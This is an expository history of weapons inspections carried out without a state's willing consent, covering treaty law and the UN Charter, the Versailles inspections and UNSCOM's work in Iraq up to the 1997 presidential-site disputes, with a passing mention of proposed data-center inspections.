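# Weapons Inspections Without Willing Consent: Iraq, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Data Centers

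## Where a right to inspect comes from

In a weapons inspection, outside officials visit a country's factories, laboratories, military bases or archives to find out whether its government holds weapons it has a duty to give up. Most inspections are routine. The government has signed a treaty and submitted a list of its sites, and inspectors visit periodically to check that the list is accurate. A few inspections take place in a non-consenting state, meaning one that never agreed to the inspection, agreed only under threat, or agreed but has since withdrawn its consent.

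Iraq is the best-known example of weapons inspections without willing consent. United Nations inspectors worked there from 1991 to 1998, and again from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. Syria since 2013 and Iran since 2025 have raised many of the same problems. Many of them also arise in recent proposals to inspect data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems.

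Under international law, a state decides by default who enters its territory. The Charter of the United Nations, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) notes that early in the twentieth century governments generally thought intrusive inspection incompatible with sovereignty. They have since grown used to it, but an inspector still needs one of three legal grounds to enter: consent that the state gave in advance by treaty, an order from the UN Security Council, or an invitation for one visit.

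### Three sources of a right to enter

A right to inspect usually comes from a treaty that the inspected state has joined. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, accepts inspections without knowing when or where they will happen. These include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at the request of another member. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) explains that a challenge inspection is hard to block because doing so takes three quarters of the votes on the Executive Council, the committee of member states that oversees the treaty from day to day. The state's consent therefore remains legally valid even though inspectors may arrive decades after it signed, against the wishes of every minister then in office.

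The weakness of treaty consent shows when a state refuses to let inspectors in. According to Trapp, the CWC's members can restrict that state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it, or take the matter to the UN. Only the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for questions of war and peace, can authorize force.

The Council can also order a state to admit inspectors. Its power to do so comes from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures, including sanctions and force. The standard example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991), which imposed inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War, though its opening lines affirmed Iraq's sovereignty. The state may well accept in writing, but this is an odd kind of consent because the order is binding either way. When the Council ordered a new round of inspections in November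 2002, Iraq's foreign minister replied that his government would "deal with" the resolution and was ready to receive the inspectors. He wrote again later that month, listing the measures in the resolution that he thought violated international law. Both letters are in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), a collection of documents for the US Congress.

Finally, a government may invite inspectors for a single visit, usually because it wants something from them. Tanner records that in September 1919 the German government asked Allied officers to begin trial inspections before the peace treaty came into force, hoping to finish within the three months planned in the draft treaty. The Allied officers stayed until 1927. A host gives up the least control by inviting inspectors, since it can choose the date and the building and can change its mind. For the same reason, a clean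 result is very weak evidence about any building the inspectors did not see.

### What a treaty can and cannot impose

Most of the general law is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), a treaty about treaties that has been in force since January 1980. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents, and Article 35 requires the consent to be express and in writing. The CWC therefore gives inspectors no right to enter a state that has not joined it without that state's consent.

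A treaty rule can still bind non-members if it also becomes customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as binding. Article 38 leaves open this possibility. Trapp gives the example of the ban on using chemical weapons in armed conflict, which is now custom. But a duty to admit inspectors is much harder to turn into custom than a ban on use. The CWC's inspections need declarations, a voting council and a trained staff, which exist only because of the treaty.

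Members of a treaty are less free to refuse inspectors. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it (Article 27), so a minister cannot turn inspectors away by citing a statute on trade secrets. A member can leave if the treaty allows it (Article 54). It then becomes a non-member state, and the treaty can no longer bind it without its consent (Article 34).

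Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the 1966 text by UN jurists on which the convention was based, calls such a treaty "absolutely void in all its parts". The coerced state cannot keep some clauses and drop the rest, and it can still object after years of going along with the treaty. The Commission wanted that state to be free to decide afresh how to deal with the state that had coerced it. The rule would void an inspection treaty that a government joined because of such a threat.

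However, Article 52 covers only the unlawful threat or use of force. The Vienna conference dealt with "military, political or economic coercion" in a separate declaration annexed to its Final Act (United Nations, 1971). The wording of the article therefore does not help a government that signs because sanctions are ruining it, or one that signs under a lawful threat of force.

### The Charter, the Council and the veto

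Whether a threat of force is lawful depends on the United Nations Charter. Eight of its provisions come up again and again in disputes over inspection:

- Article 2(4): members may not threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence.
- Article 2(7): the UN may not intervene in a state's essentially domestic affairs, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII.
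- Article 25: members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions.
- Article 39: the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and recommends or decides what to do.
- Article 40: the Council may first call for provisional measures, to keep matters from getting worse.
- Article 41: the Council may order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties.
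- Article 42: if those measures are inadequate, or would be, the Council may take military action.
- Article 51: a state may defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

None of these mentions inspectors. The Council's power to send them comes most naturally from Articles 39 and 41, since the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention does not invalidate an order of this kind, because the order is not a treaty. The Convention covers agreements between states, whereas the order is a decision of a UN body. The target's duty to obey it comes from Article 25 of the UN Charter, which the target accepted when it joined the UN. If the target also signs an agreement under threat of force, that agreement is still valid provided that the Council authorized the force, because Article 52 applies only to force that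 violates the Charter. Nor can the target use another treaty to avoid the order. As a delegate reminded the legal committee of the UN General Assembly in 1963, Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in any other agreement.

This is sound law, but it uses the word "consent" very loosely. By this reasoning, when Iraq joined the UN in 1945, it agreed to whatever the Council might order in 1991. A government can object that it promised to obey only decisions that accord with the Charter, and Iraq made roughly this objection in its second letter of November 2002. The objection rarely succeeds, because the Charter doesn't expressly give any court the power to strike down a Council decision.

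A state acting alone has a much weaker legal basis for demanding inspections. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force, such as a threat to bomb a laboratory unless inspectors are let in. The right of self-defense in Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about whether those words cover an attack that a state only expects.

The Council is also limited by its own voting rule. Under Article 27, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The five permanent members are China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of them can therefore veto such a decision by voting against it.

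A Security Council resolution can pass even when permanent members abstain. The Congressional Research Service lists 39 resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait between 1992 and 2002, seven of which were not unanimous. One of the seven, in December 1999, created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which later resumed inspections in Iraq. It passed by 11 votes to none, with China, France and Russia abstaining. Abstaining lets a permanent member withhold support without being blamed for a veto. It also shows the target government that the Council is divided, which will probably matter more to its decision on admitting inspectors than the resolution's legal force.

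A permanent member of the Security Council may veto Chapter VII measures against itself, because the Article 27 rule that a party to a dispute must abstain applies only to votes on peaceful settlement. The Council therefore cannot order inspectors into any of the five permanent members against its will, or into a country that one of them is determined to shield. This matters a good deal for data centers in the United States and China, which are both permanent members.

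### How to measure access

A right to inspect can turn out to be worth little at the gate. To compare one case with another it helps to break access into five parts, each of which an outsider can check afterwards:

1. Delay before entry: the time between the moment the host learns which site the inspectors want and the moment they are inside. An hour may be enough to burn papers. Moving heavy machinery takes longer.
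2. Places open: declared sites only, any site at all, or any site outside some exempt class such as palaces or military headquarters.
3. People who may be questioned: which officials and scientists, and whether a government minder sits in the room.
4. Records and samples that may be taken: whether inspectors can copy documents and carry them off, and whether they can send soil, dust or material to a laboratory of their own choice.
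5. Freedom from surveillance by the host: whether the host can listen to the inspectors' rooms and telephones, and so learn tonight where they mean to go tomorrow.

Surveillance is easy to overlook, and it can cancel out the benefit of a short delay between announcing a search and starting it. If the host has been eavesdropping on inspectors at their hotel, it may already know about a search planned without notice.

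Resolution 1441 of November 2002, which ordered the last round of inspections in Iraq, demanded very broad access. According to a summary by the Congressional Research Service, Iraq had to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access" to all places, including underground ones, and to records and vehicles. It also had to let them interview anyone they wished in private. The word "private" is the only part of these terms that addresses eavesdropping.

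Even before the UN existed, inspectors had broad legal rights that were hard to use in practice. After the First World War, when a victor could still lawfully dictate a peace, the Allies drew up the Treaty of Versailles without letting Germany negotiate. Article 205 entitled their officers to go anywhere in German territory as often as they thought desirable. The treaty's text would get full marks for places and delay. Tanner counts 33,381 control missions, all at German expense. They achieved a great deal, especially after the Allies threatened in 1921 to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed more than 5.8 million rifles and carbines. But six hundred hidden gun barrels turned up in a single Saxon plant, crowds stoned the officers' cars, and the inspectors resorted to informers, who could earn up to 2.5 percent of the value of what they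 revealed.

French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations, and German passive resistance then halted the inspections for almost two years. Tanner concludes that imposed disarmament depends on the international situation, and above all on whether the powers behind it stay determined and united, which Britain and France did not. Late in 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German military had been making warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors' right to visit any point in Germany did not apply. Days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors anyway.

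## Iraq, 1991–1995: how UN inspectors got in and what they destroyed

The UN inspectors who entered Iraq in May 1991, like the Allied officers in Germany seventy years earlier, worked under terms that the defeated government had no part in writing and had a timetable of about three months. An embargo also put pressure on Iraq to comply, because the Security Council had promised to end it once the weapons were gone.

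### The bargain in Resolution 687

On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the conditions for a formal ceasefire in the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and the laboratories and factories that developed and made them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any material that could be used in them. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this. Iraq accepted the resolution on 6 April.

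Iraq was promised that disarmament would bring back its oil trade, but this was not guaranteed, because it required "Council agreement", which any permanent member could veto. The terms for lifting the ban on selling goods to Iraq were even looser. The Council would review that ban every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything.

The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, inspected Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, inspected the nuclear program with UNSCOM's help. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it owned. The UN then had 45 days to write a plan and, once the Security Council approved it, another 45 days to carry it out.

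The inspection process assumed that Iraq would declare its weapons honestly. According to the United Nations chronology of the inspections, Iraq declared on 18 April 1991 that it had some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, but no biological weapons program.

### The letters of May 1991

Resolution 687 ordered inspections but did not specify what powers inspectors would have in Iraq. UN officials drafted these powers and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May as a proposed exchange of letters between the Secretary-General and Iraq's foreign minister. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), a study by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that Iraq first rejected them as an undue infringement on its sovereignty. Iraq accepted them after heavy pressure from the Security Council, including an implicit threat to resume the war.

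The letters, which the United Nations (1991) printed in its legal yearbook, entitled inspectors to:

- enter and leave Iraq without delay, and travel inside it without advance notice;
- go into any site, above or below ground, whether or not Iraq had declared it;
- inspect any number of sites at the same time;
- demand, examine and copy any relevant record, and keep or remove any relevant item;
- conduct interviews;
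- take photographs and video, from the ground or the air;
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis;
- install cameras and other monitoring equipment;
- use their own radio and satellite links, and send mail that Iraq could not censor.

The letters' provisions on places, records and samples seem complete, but those on people and surveillance were much less thorough. Inspectors had the right to conduct interviews, with no guarantee of privacy, and Iraqi officials later filmed the interviews and limited them to a few senior staff. The letters made UN premises inviolable but did not expressly ban microphones or telephone taps.

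The foreign minister's acceptance is dated 17 May, when inspectors had already been in the country for three days. The first nuclear team flew out of Vienna early on 14 May, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by an official who led one of the later teams. The UN chronology dates the agreement from 14 May, presumably because the letters were to take effect when the first inspectors arrived.

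### A surprise inspection, from New York to the gate

Tucker describes how a typical surprise inspection worked once UNSCOM was well established. Analysts at UN headquarters in New York chose the target using Iraq's declarations, suppliers' sales records, tips from governments and photographs taken by an American U-2 plane on loan. They gave the team a narrow task, such as searching one building for missile records. Governments lent experts for the team, often from national weapons laboratories, for two weeks or more. Teams ranged from three members to more than fifty.

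The team gathered in Bahrain to train and study a site map. They also collected cash and the blue UN certificates that replaced their passports. A German military plane then took them to Habbaniyah air base, about 70 kilometers west of Baghdad, and a bus took them into the city. They worked from the Canal, a former hotel where UNSCOM had offices, laboratories and a radio room. The chief inspector met Iraqi officials, presented the team's credentials and explained the mission's purpose.

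On the day of the search, the team set off with its Iraqi escorts, known as minders, and took a roundabout route so the minders would not guess the destination until the last moment. At the gate, the inspectors told the workers to stay until the search was over. Helicopters hovered above the perimeter to make sure nobody carried anything out. The team then went through the building, questioned staff and, at some chemical and biological plants, took samples back to the Canal Hotel.

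Inspectors found it harder to reach distant sites without warning. They needed a helicopter, and Iraq insisted on fifteen hours' notice so that its air defenses would not shoot the helicopter down. Inspectors tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace, but an official who knew that the block contained one secret plant could guess that the plant was the target and had fifteen hours to act.

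### Shots, sieges and air raids

The first serious clash came in June 1991 over calutrons, machines that use huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes and can produce material for a bomb. The United States had used them in the 1940s and then abandoned the method, so hardly any Western analysts were looking for them. The first nuclear team left Iraq in May without finding any. Thorne writes that reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, just outside Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center.

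A second team, led by the American inspector David Kay, went to find them. Soldiers turned the inspectors away from the Abu Ghraib barracks on 23 and 25 June. By the time the inspectors got in on 26 June, the equipment was gone, according to a United Nations photograph caption. Two days later the team arrived unannounced at a military camp in Fallujah. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads half uncovered. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the convoy.

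That same day the UN Security Council (1991) demanded "immediate and unimpeded access" and sent the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA to Baghdad. They left without the full declaration they wanted. But on 7 July, as the photographs circulated and pressure grew for tighter sanctions, Iraq handed over a list of its uranium enrichment equipment and where to find it. Iraq also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA.

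On 15 August, the Council adopted Resolution 707, which demanded full disclosure and "immediate, unconditional, and unrestricted access". It also found Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms. *A Chronology of Diminishing Response* (Saiontz, 1997) reports that, since the Gulf War, governments had understood that phrase to permit members to enforce the resolutions by military action of their own.

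On 6 September, within weeks of the new resolution, Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use helicopters. A missile inspector's diary from that month, published by the US military's Gulf War archive GulfLINK (1997), shows how an inspection could simply stop. On 10 September the inspector's team learned that it would do no more inspecting. Its members spent the next few days at the pool, the duty-free store and the market until a plane came for them.

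The best-known standoff began on 24 September 1991. Acting on intelligence, Kay's new team had entered two buildings in central Baghdad from which Iraq ran its nuclear weapons project, and found a large quantity of documents left behind. Robert Gallucci, UNSCOM's deputy head, was there. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reports that the inspectors had rehearsed the search in another country. Iraqi officials took back one batch of papers. The inspectors refused to surrender a second batch, some of which they had hidden in their clothes, and soldiers kept the inspectors in the parking lot for four days.

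Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free U.N. observers* (1991) reported that the team had 44 members and that Kay gave CNN a telephone interview during the siege. Television coverage made it difficult for either side to back down quietly. According to the UN chronology, Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents after the Council's president issued a statement threatening enforcement action by member states. The documents included a progress report on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear core. In mid-October Iraq acknowledged that it had studied how to build a nuclear weapon.

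The inspectors were much less successful in July 1992. On 5 July an UNSCOM team arrived at the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad to look for missile archives. Iraq refused to let the team in, and the inspectors stayed outside for 17 days. Tucker writes that Iraq backed down when the Council threatened military action, and then allowed a full inspection. But PBS reports in its chronology of the crisis that the inspectors left because they were in danger and the Council seemed unwilling to threaten force.

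The dates support PBS's account. A seventeen-day watch starting on 5 July would have ended on 22 July, but according to the UN chronology, Iraq refused access until 29 July, so the team probably gave up its watch about a week before anyone got in. Saiontz also notes that in its 6 July statement the Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" but did not repeat its earlier threats. When inspectors entered, they found signs that someone had removed material in the meantime.

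In January 1993, American, British and French forces attacked targets in Iraq after Iraq had barred UNSCOM's aircraft and the Council had twice warned of "serious consequences". On 19 January, Iraq announced that the flights could resume. The raids were also a response to Iraqi violations of the no-fly zones. According to Saiontz, the Council never met to approve the attacks, and Russia, Italy and Denmark were among the governments that privately complained about them.

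Threats were less effective at winning the daily cooperation that long-term monitoring needed. Resolution 715, of 11 October 1991, approved plans to monitor Iraqi factories indefinitely and required Iraq to accept the inspectors unconditionally. Iraq called the plans unlawful and, despite the air raids, did not accept them until 26 November 1993. Tucker thinks confrontations became rarer in these years because Iraq wanted to look respectable enough to get the embargo lifted, which would mean that the embargo reduced confrontations when cruise missiles had not.

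### Why surprise visits found less after 1992

The UN learned a great deal about Iraq's nuclear and missile programs from the early surprise inspections. After 1992, Tucker writes, inspectors repeatedly raided sites that intelligence agencies had recommended and found nothing. He blames Iraqi counterintelligence for much of this. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones, listened to UN radio traffic and placed spies inside UNSCOM's Baghdad office. Some supposedly secret targets had been cleaned out so carefully that the Iraqis had plainly known inspectors were coming.

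UNSCOM was slow to respond, partly because UN staff expect to share information rather than keep it secret. It eventually took steps that Tucker calls modest, setting up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, restricting the circulation of its reports and giving inspectors call signs so that eavesdroppers would not know who was speaking.

Iraq also began destroying evidence before many inspectors arrived. Two weeks before the first biological team reached the Salman Pak laboratory in August 1991, Iraqis tore down the buildings that had held fermenters and a chamber for testing germ aerosols. They crushed the chamber, burned documents and spread fresh dirt over the site. At nuclear sites they poured concrete over telltale features and painted floors to spoil samples.

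A raid may also find nothing because there is nothing left to find. In October 1993, 85 inspectors spent a month looking for missiles at more than thirty sites, searching some of the sites with ground-penetrating radar slung from helicopters. They found no banned weapons, according to a UN account in the legal database vLex, and Iraq gave them all the support they asked for. Inspectors at the time could not tell whether Iraq had hidden its missiles well or no longer had any.

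### Seventeen tons of growth media

The inspectors did their best detective work of these years without a raid, by looking into growth media, the nutrient mixtures on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a germ weapons plant needs far more.

UNSCOM learned from Western suppliers that an Iraqi state purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media in 1988. In its April 1995 report to the Security Council, printed by the United Nations (1995), UNSCOM could account for only about 22 tons, which were still in storage. That left 17 tons missing. Iraq said that the import had been for hospitals and that its size was a one-time mistake. By Iraq's own figures, however, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year:

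- missing media: 17,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 85 years of hospital use;
- total import: 39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years of hospital use.

Both results are minimums because the hospitals actually used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years, and the hospitals would have used less than one ton in that time.

The packaging was also unsuitable for hospitals. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals buy them in packs of a kilogram or less, but these had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipment left out the types that hospitals use most, and the types it contained were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Iraq said that rioters had destroyed the missing 17 tons in provincial hospitals after the Gulf War, along with all the paperwork. It produced delivery documents and then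 admitted that it had "recreated" them. Nobody had tried to restock the hospitals, although Iraq still had tons of the same media in good condition.

These findings proved that Iraq's explanation was false, but not that it had made a weapon. UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of the material to produce germ warfare agents. Tucker credits the findings with persuading the Council to keep sanctions in place when France and Russia wanted to lift them. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological program, though it still denied having put any germs into weapons.

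The arithmetic worked because it relied mainly on suppliers' sales records, which were kept outside Iraq, where Iraqi officials couldn't destroy them. Physical access had revealed less. UNSCOM already had sixteen monitoring cameras at Al Hakam, a desert plant southwest of Baghdad that Iraq said made animal feed. Many inspectors doubted that biological weapons had been made there, because the plant lacked the safety equipment they would have expected. Iraq later admitted that it had produced thousands of liters of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin at Al Hakam before the inspections began.

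### Hussein Kamel's defection

On 8 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the man who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq had just threatened to end all cooperation unless the Security Council made progress toward lifting sanctions by 31 August. According to PBS, UNSCOM had been close to declaring its work complete earlier that year.

When Ekeus went to Amman to question him, Kamel recognized the UN interpreter as one of the spies he had planted inside UNSCOM and refused to talk in front of the interpreter. Tucker takes this story from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

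Most of what came to light after Kamel's defection came from the Iraqi government itself. It could not know what he would reveal, so it hurried to reveal things first. It blamed him for hiding the truth and led inspectors to a chicken farm outside Baghdad that he supposedly owned. The sheds held crates containing some 40 tons of documents, videotapes, computer disks and banned hardware. Iraq also dropped its deadline and withdrew the biological declaration it had made days or weeks before.

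Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. Ekeus reported in October that Iraq had deployed bombs and long-range missile warheads filled with these agents and made them ready for use (vLex, *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*). Iraq also admitted that it had begun a crash program to build a nuclear weapon, and that it had made more progress than it had said with the nerve agent VX and with developing its own long-range missiles.

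UNSCOM had forced Iraq to admit to an offensive germ program five weeks before Kamel defected, so the inspections had some success without his help. Tucker suggests that being caught in such lies may have created tensions in the regime that helped drive him out. But four years of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted had not established that Iraq once had germ warheads ready to fire.

### What inspectors destroyed and what Iraq destroyed in secret

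By 1995 the UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of a very large arsenal, sometimes by crude methods. A diary in the GulfLINK archive describes Iraqis emptying tanks of nitric acid, an ingredient of missile fuel, by shooting holes in them. This released a red cloud, and the head of the UN team retreated directly downwind, the same way the cloud was drifting.

Chemical weapons made up most of the material destroyed. Iraq declared that it had 127,941 filled and empty chemical munitions in January 1991, according to a UN report reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Inspectors dealt with fewer than that, because the figure covers the stock before the Gulf War bombing. Tucker puts the number destroyed during the UN operation in the tens of thousands. UNSCOM also destroyed nearly 1.8 million liters, more than 1.04 million kilograms and 648 barrels of the chemicals used to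 make poison gas, according to another UN account in vLex. UNSCOM finished the main chemical destruction program in June 1994.

The IAEA supervised the destruction of the calutron magnets, which Iraq had tried to blow up but were too thick. It also shipped out Soviet-made highly enriched uranium fuel and removed six grams of plutonium that Iraq had produced in secret. Al Hakam stood until the summer of 1996, when UNSCOM had it leveled with explosives.

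The division between supervised and secret destruction is especially clear with missiles. In December 1992 Ekeus reported that all the missiles "identified as requiring destruction" were gone, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. But Iraq had originally declared only 53 missiles. In March 1992 it admitted to hiding another 89, along with chemical weapons, and said that it had destroyed most of these weapons itself in the summer of 1991.

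Resolution 687 required international supervision of the destruction of Iraq's weapons, so Iraq broke the ceasefire terms by destroying some without inspectors present. Inspectors could count the missiles they destroyed themselves, but they had to work out how many Iraq had destroyed from wreckage, import records and the testimony of officials who had already lied to them. If a missile was unaccounted for, Iraq might have blown it up without documenting it or might still have it, and the right to enter sites could not settle which.

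## Iraq, 1996–1998: searches of security services and presidential sites

The crates that Iraq handed over after Hussein Kamel's defection proved that somebody had gathered weapons papers from across the country and hidden them from inspectors for four years. To find out who, UNSCOM searched from early 1996 for the people, trucks and hiding places used in the concealment, as well as for the weapons. This took its teams to the gates of the security organizations that protected Saddam Hussein and kept him in power.

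### From the weapons to the people hiding them

UNSCOM argued in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) that so much material could not have stayed hidden for so long unless some organization was moving and guarding it. If that organization still existed, it might be hiding missiles too, and it could hide new ones after UNSCOM left Iraq.

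In interviews in May 1996, Iraqi officials admitted to an organized campaign from mid-1991 to March 1993 to collect documents on how to make the banned weapons. They also admitted that officers of the Special Republican Guard had looked after the chicken-farm papers until August 1995. But they insisted that this was all Kamel's doing, with the help of two officers from his own bodyguard. They said the government had learned about the farm from his girlfriend, one day before it called in the inspectors. In August 1996 Iraq conceded that it had made up the girlfriend to keep UNSCOM away from the security services.

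The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that the Special Republican Guard's main job was to protect the regime. An inspector who searched its bases for missile documents would also learn where the president's guards were stationed and how they communicated. In September 1996, Iraq complained that the United States was using UNSCOM to collect this sort of military intelligence. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, called the charge baseless, though later disclosures about American eavesdropping gave it some support. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (1997), Iraq called the theory of a concealment mechanism "a long series of lies".

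### The standoffs of 1996

At about nine in the evening on Friday 8 March 1996, an UNSCOM team arrived at the Irrigation Ministry in Baghdad to look for missile parts and documents. Iraq refused to let it in. According to a timeline reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, an Iraqi general offered to let UNSCOM's deputy chairman and some foreign diplomats enter, but only to confirm that the building was the Irrigation Ministry. UNSCOM declined. The next morning, the ministry's staff walked past the waiting inspectors into work.

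Ekeus spent the night on the telephone with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, and they agreed that 13 inspectors could enter and call in more. The standoff had lasted 18 hours, and the inspectors found an incinerator burning inside. Asked about it, Iraq's UN ambassador replied, "It is bad for the environment but that is life." Tucker reports that UNSCOM's deputy chairman thought any incriminating papers had probably been destroyed by the time the standoff ended.

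On 11 March the same team waited 11 hours outside an underground Republican Guard barracks southeast of Baghdad, where American officials suspected that Iraq kept missile launchers. Shorter disputes followed at two more military sites. Aziz wrote to the Security Council that the inspectors had found none of the things they were looking for. He argued that nothing could have been smuggled out, because more than fifty inspectors had surrounded the buildings while helicopters photographed them. This argument is reasonable for missiles but weak for documents, which can be burned indoors.

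Ekeus credited the Council with ending the first standoff. It had summoned Iraq's ambassador within hours and agreed to meet again the next morning if the team was still outside. Evidently, a united Council could still get inspectors into a site, but not quickly enough to protect documents.

In June Iraq went further and refused inspectors access outright. According to Tucker, Iraq declared five Guard bases in and around Baghdad off-limits, while the United Nations reports that it turned inspectors away from four of the six sites they had chosen. The Council voted unanimously on 12 June to demand access, and Iraq refused again the next day. Iraqi troops aimed antiaircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. On 14 June, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996), the Iraqi pilot aboard one of the helicopters forbade it to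 fly over a base, calling the base sensitive.

### The rules for sensitive sites

Ekeus flew to Baghdad and came back with a compromise on 22 June. Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access everywhere, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus issued special rules for a small number of sensitive sites. Iraq named the organizations it had in mind: two intelligence and security services, the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard.

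When a team reached such a site, Iraq could declare it sensitive, and all movement inside then had to stop. The inspectors watched the exits from the ground and the air until a senior Iraqi official arrived, and a small group, four people in one case, went in first. UNSCOM accepted the delay and the smaller entry team in return for a promise that nothing would move while it waited.

Ekeus later told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war that everyone on the Council welcomed the rules except the United States and Britain. The inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* also quotes Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, who wrote that both the Americans and the Iraqis thought the rules limited UNSCOM's rights.

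Ekeus said at the time that he was convinced the standoff was over, according to Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access*. Less than four weeks later, Iraq stopped a team on the road to another site, saying that the route crossed "presidential areas". Inspectors got in on 21 July and found that the site was a Special Republican Guard transport and communications base. Iraq acknowledged that vehicles nearby might have looked suspicious, but said they had been carrying concrete pillars about the size and shape of Scud missiles. In August it refused to let UNSCOM see the pillars.

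The weak point of the rules was the promise to freeze movement. On 17 September 1997, inspectors waited 50 minutes for a senior official outside a site in central Baghdad. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), they filmed people inside moving files, burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river. Four days earlier, Iraqis aboard a helicopter had manhandled a UN inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside another sensitive site.

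Access to people was no better at first. In June 1997 UNSCOM asked to interview 18 Iraqis and was able to interview only one. After the Council protested, Iraq produced nearly everyone UNSCOM asked for, but their accounts were fragmentary and often contradicted each other.

These disputes involved only a small part of UNSCOM's work. Iraq obstructed inspections of its security services but cooperated with those of factories. Between April and October 1997, visiting teams made more than 170 site inspections and resident teams more than 700, and UNSCOM acknowledged that most went ahead without hindrance.

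### What the searches found

The searches of the security services produced very little. UNSCOM blamed Iraq's obstruction, and told the Council in October 1997 that with full access it was "highly likely" to find banned items. This was a reasonable guess, since Iraq had just admitted to lying. But the obstruction was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than it looked, because Iraq also had reasons unrelated to weapons for keeping foreigners away from its president's guards. The American-led search after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles.

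UNSCOM learned much more from the remains of destroyed missiles. Iraq had imported 819 long-range missiles, and by October 1997 the inspectors could account for 817 of them. The hardest to trace were 85 that Iraq said it had blown up in secret in 1991. In November 1996 Iraq blocked UNSCOM from sending engine remains abroad for analysis, but it allowed this in February 1997, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Laboratories in France, Russia and the United States then helped UNSCOM identify engines from 83 of the 85.

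Iraq said it had buried nine truckloads of missile engine parts at Al Alam, near Tikrit. In September 1997 inspectors dug up the site. Everything they found fitted into one 12-ton truck and amounted to 10 to 15 percent of the major components Iraq had declared. After the team left, Iraq announced that it had secretly dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them down to keep UNSCOM from learning how far Iraq's missile engine program had advanced, but it offered no documents to support this.

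### The presidential sites

In late September and early October 1997, Iraq blocked three inspections while the inspectors were on their way, saying they were heading for "presidential/residential" sites. The chief inspector offered to apply the sensitive-site rules, but Iraq still refused. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had replaced Ekeus in July, told Aziz that UNSCOM could not accept a class of sites it was forbidden to enter.

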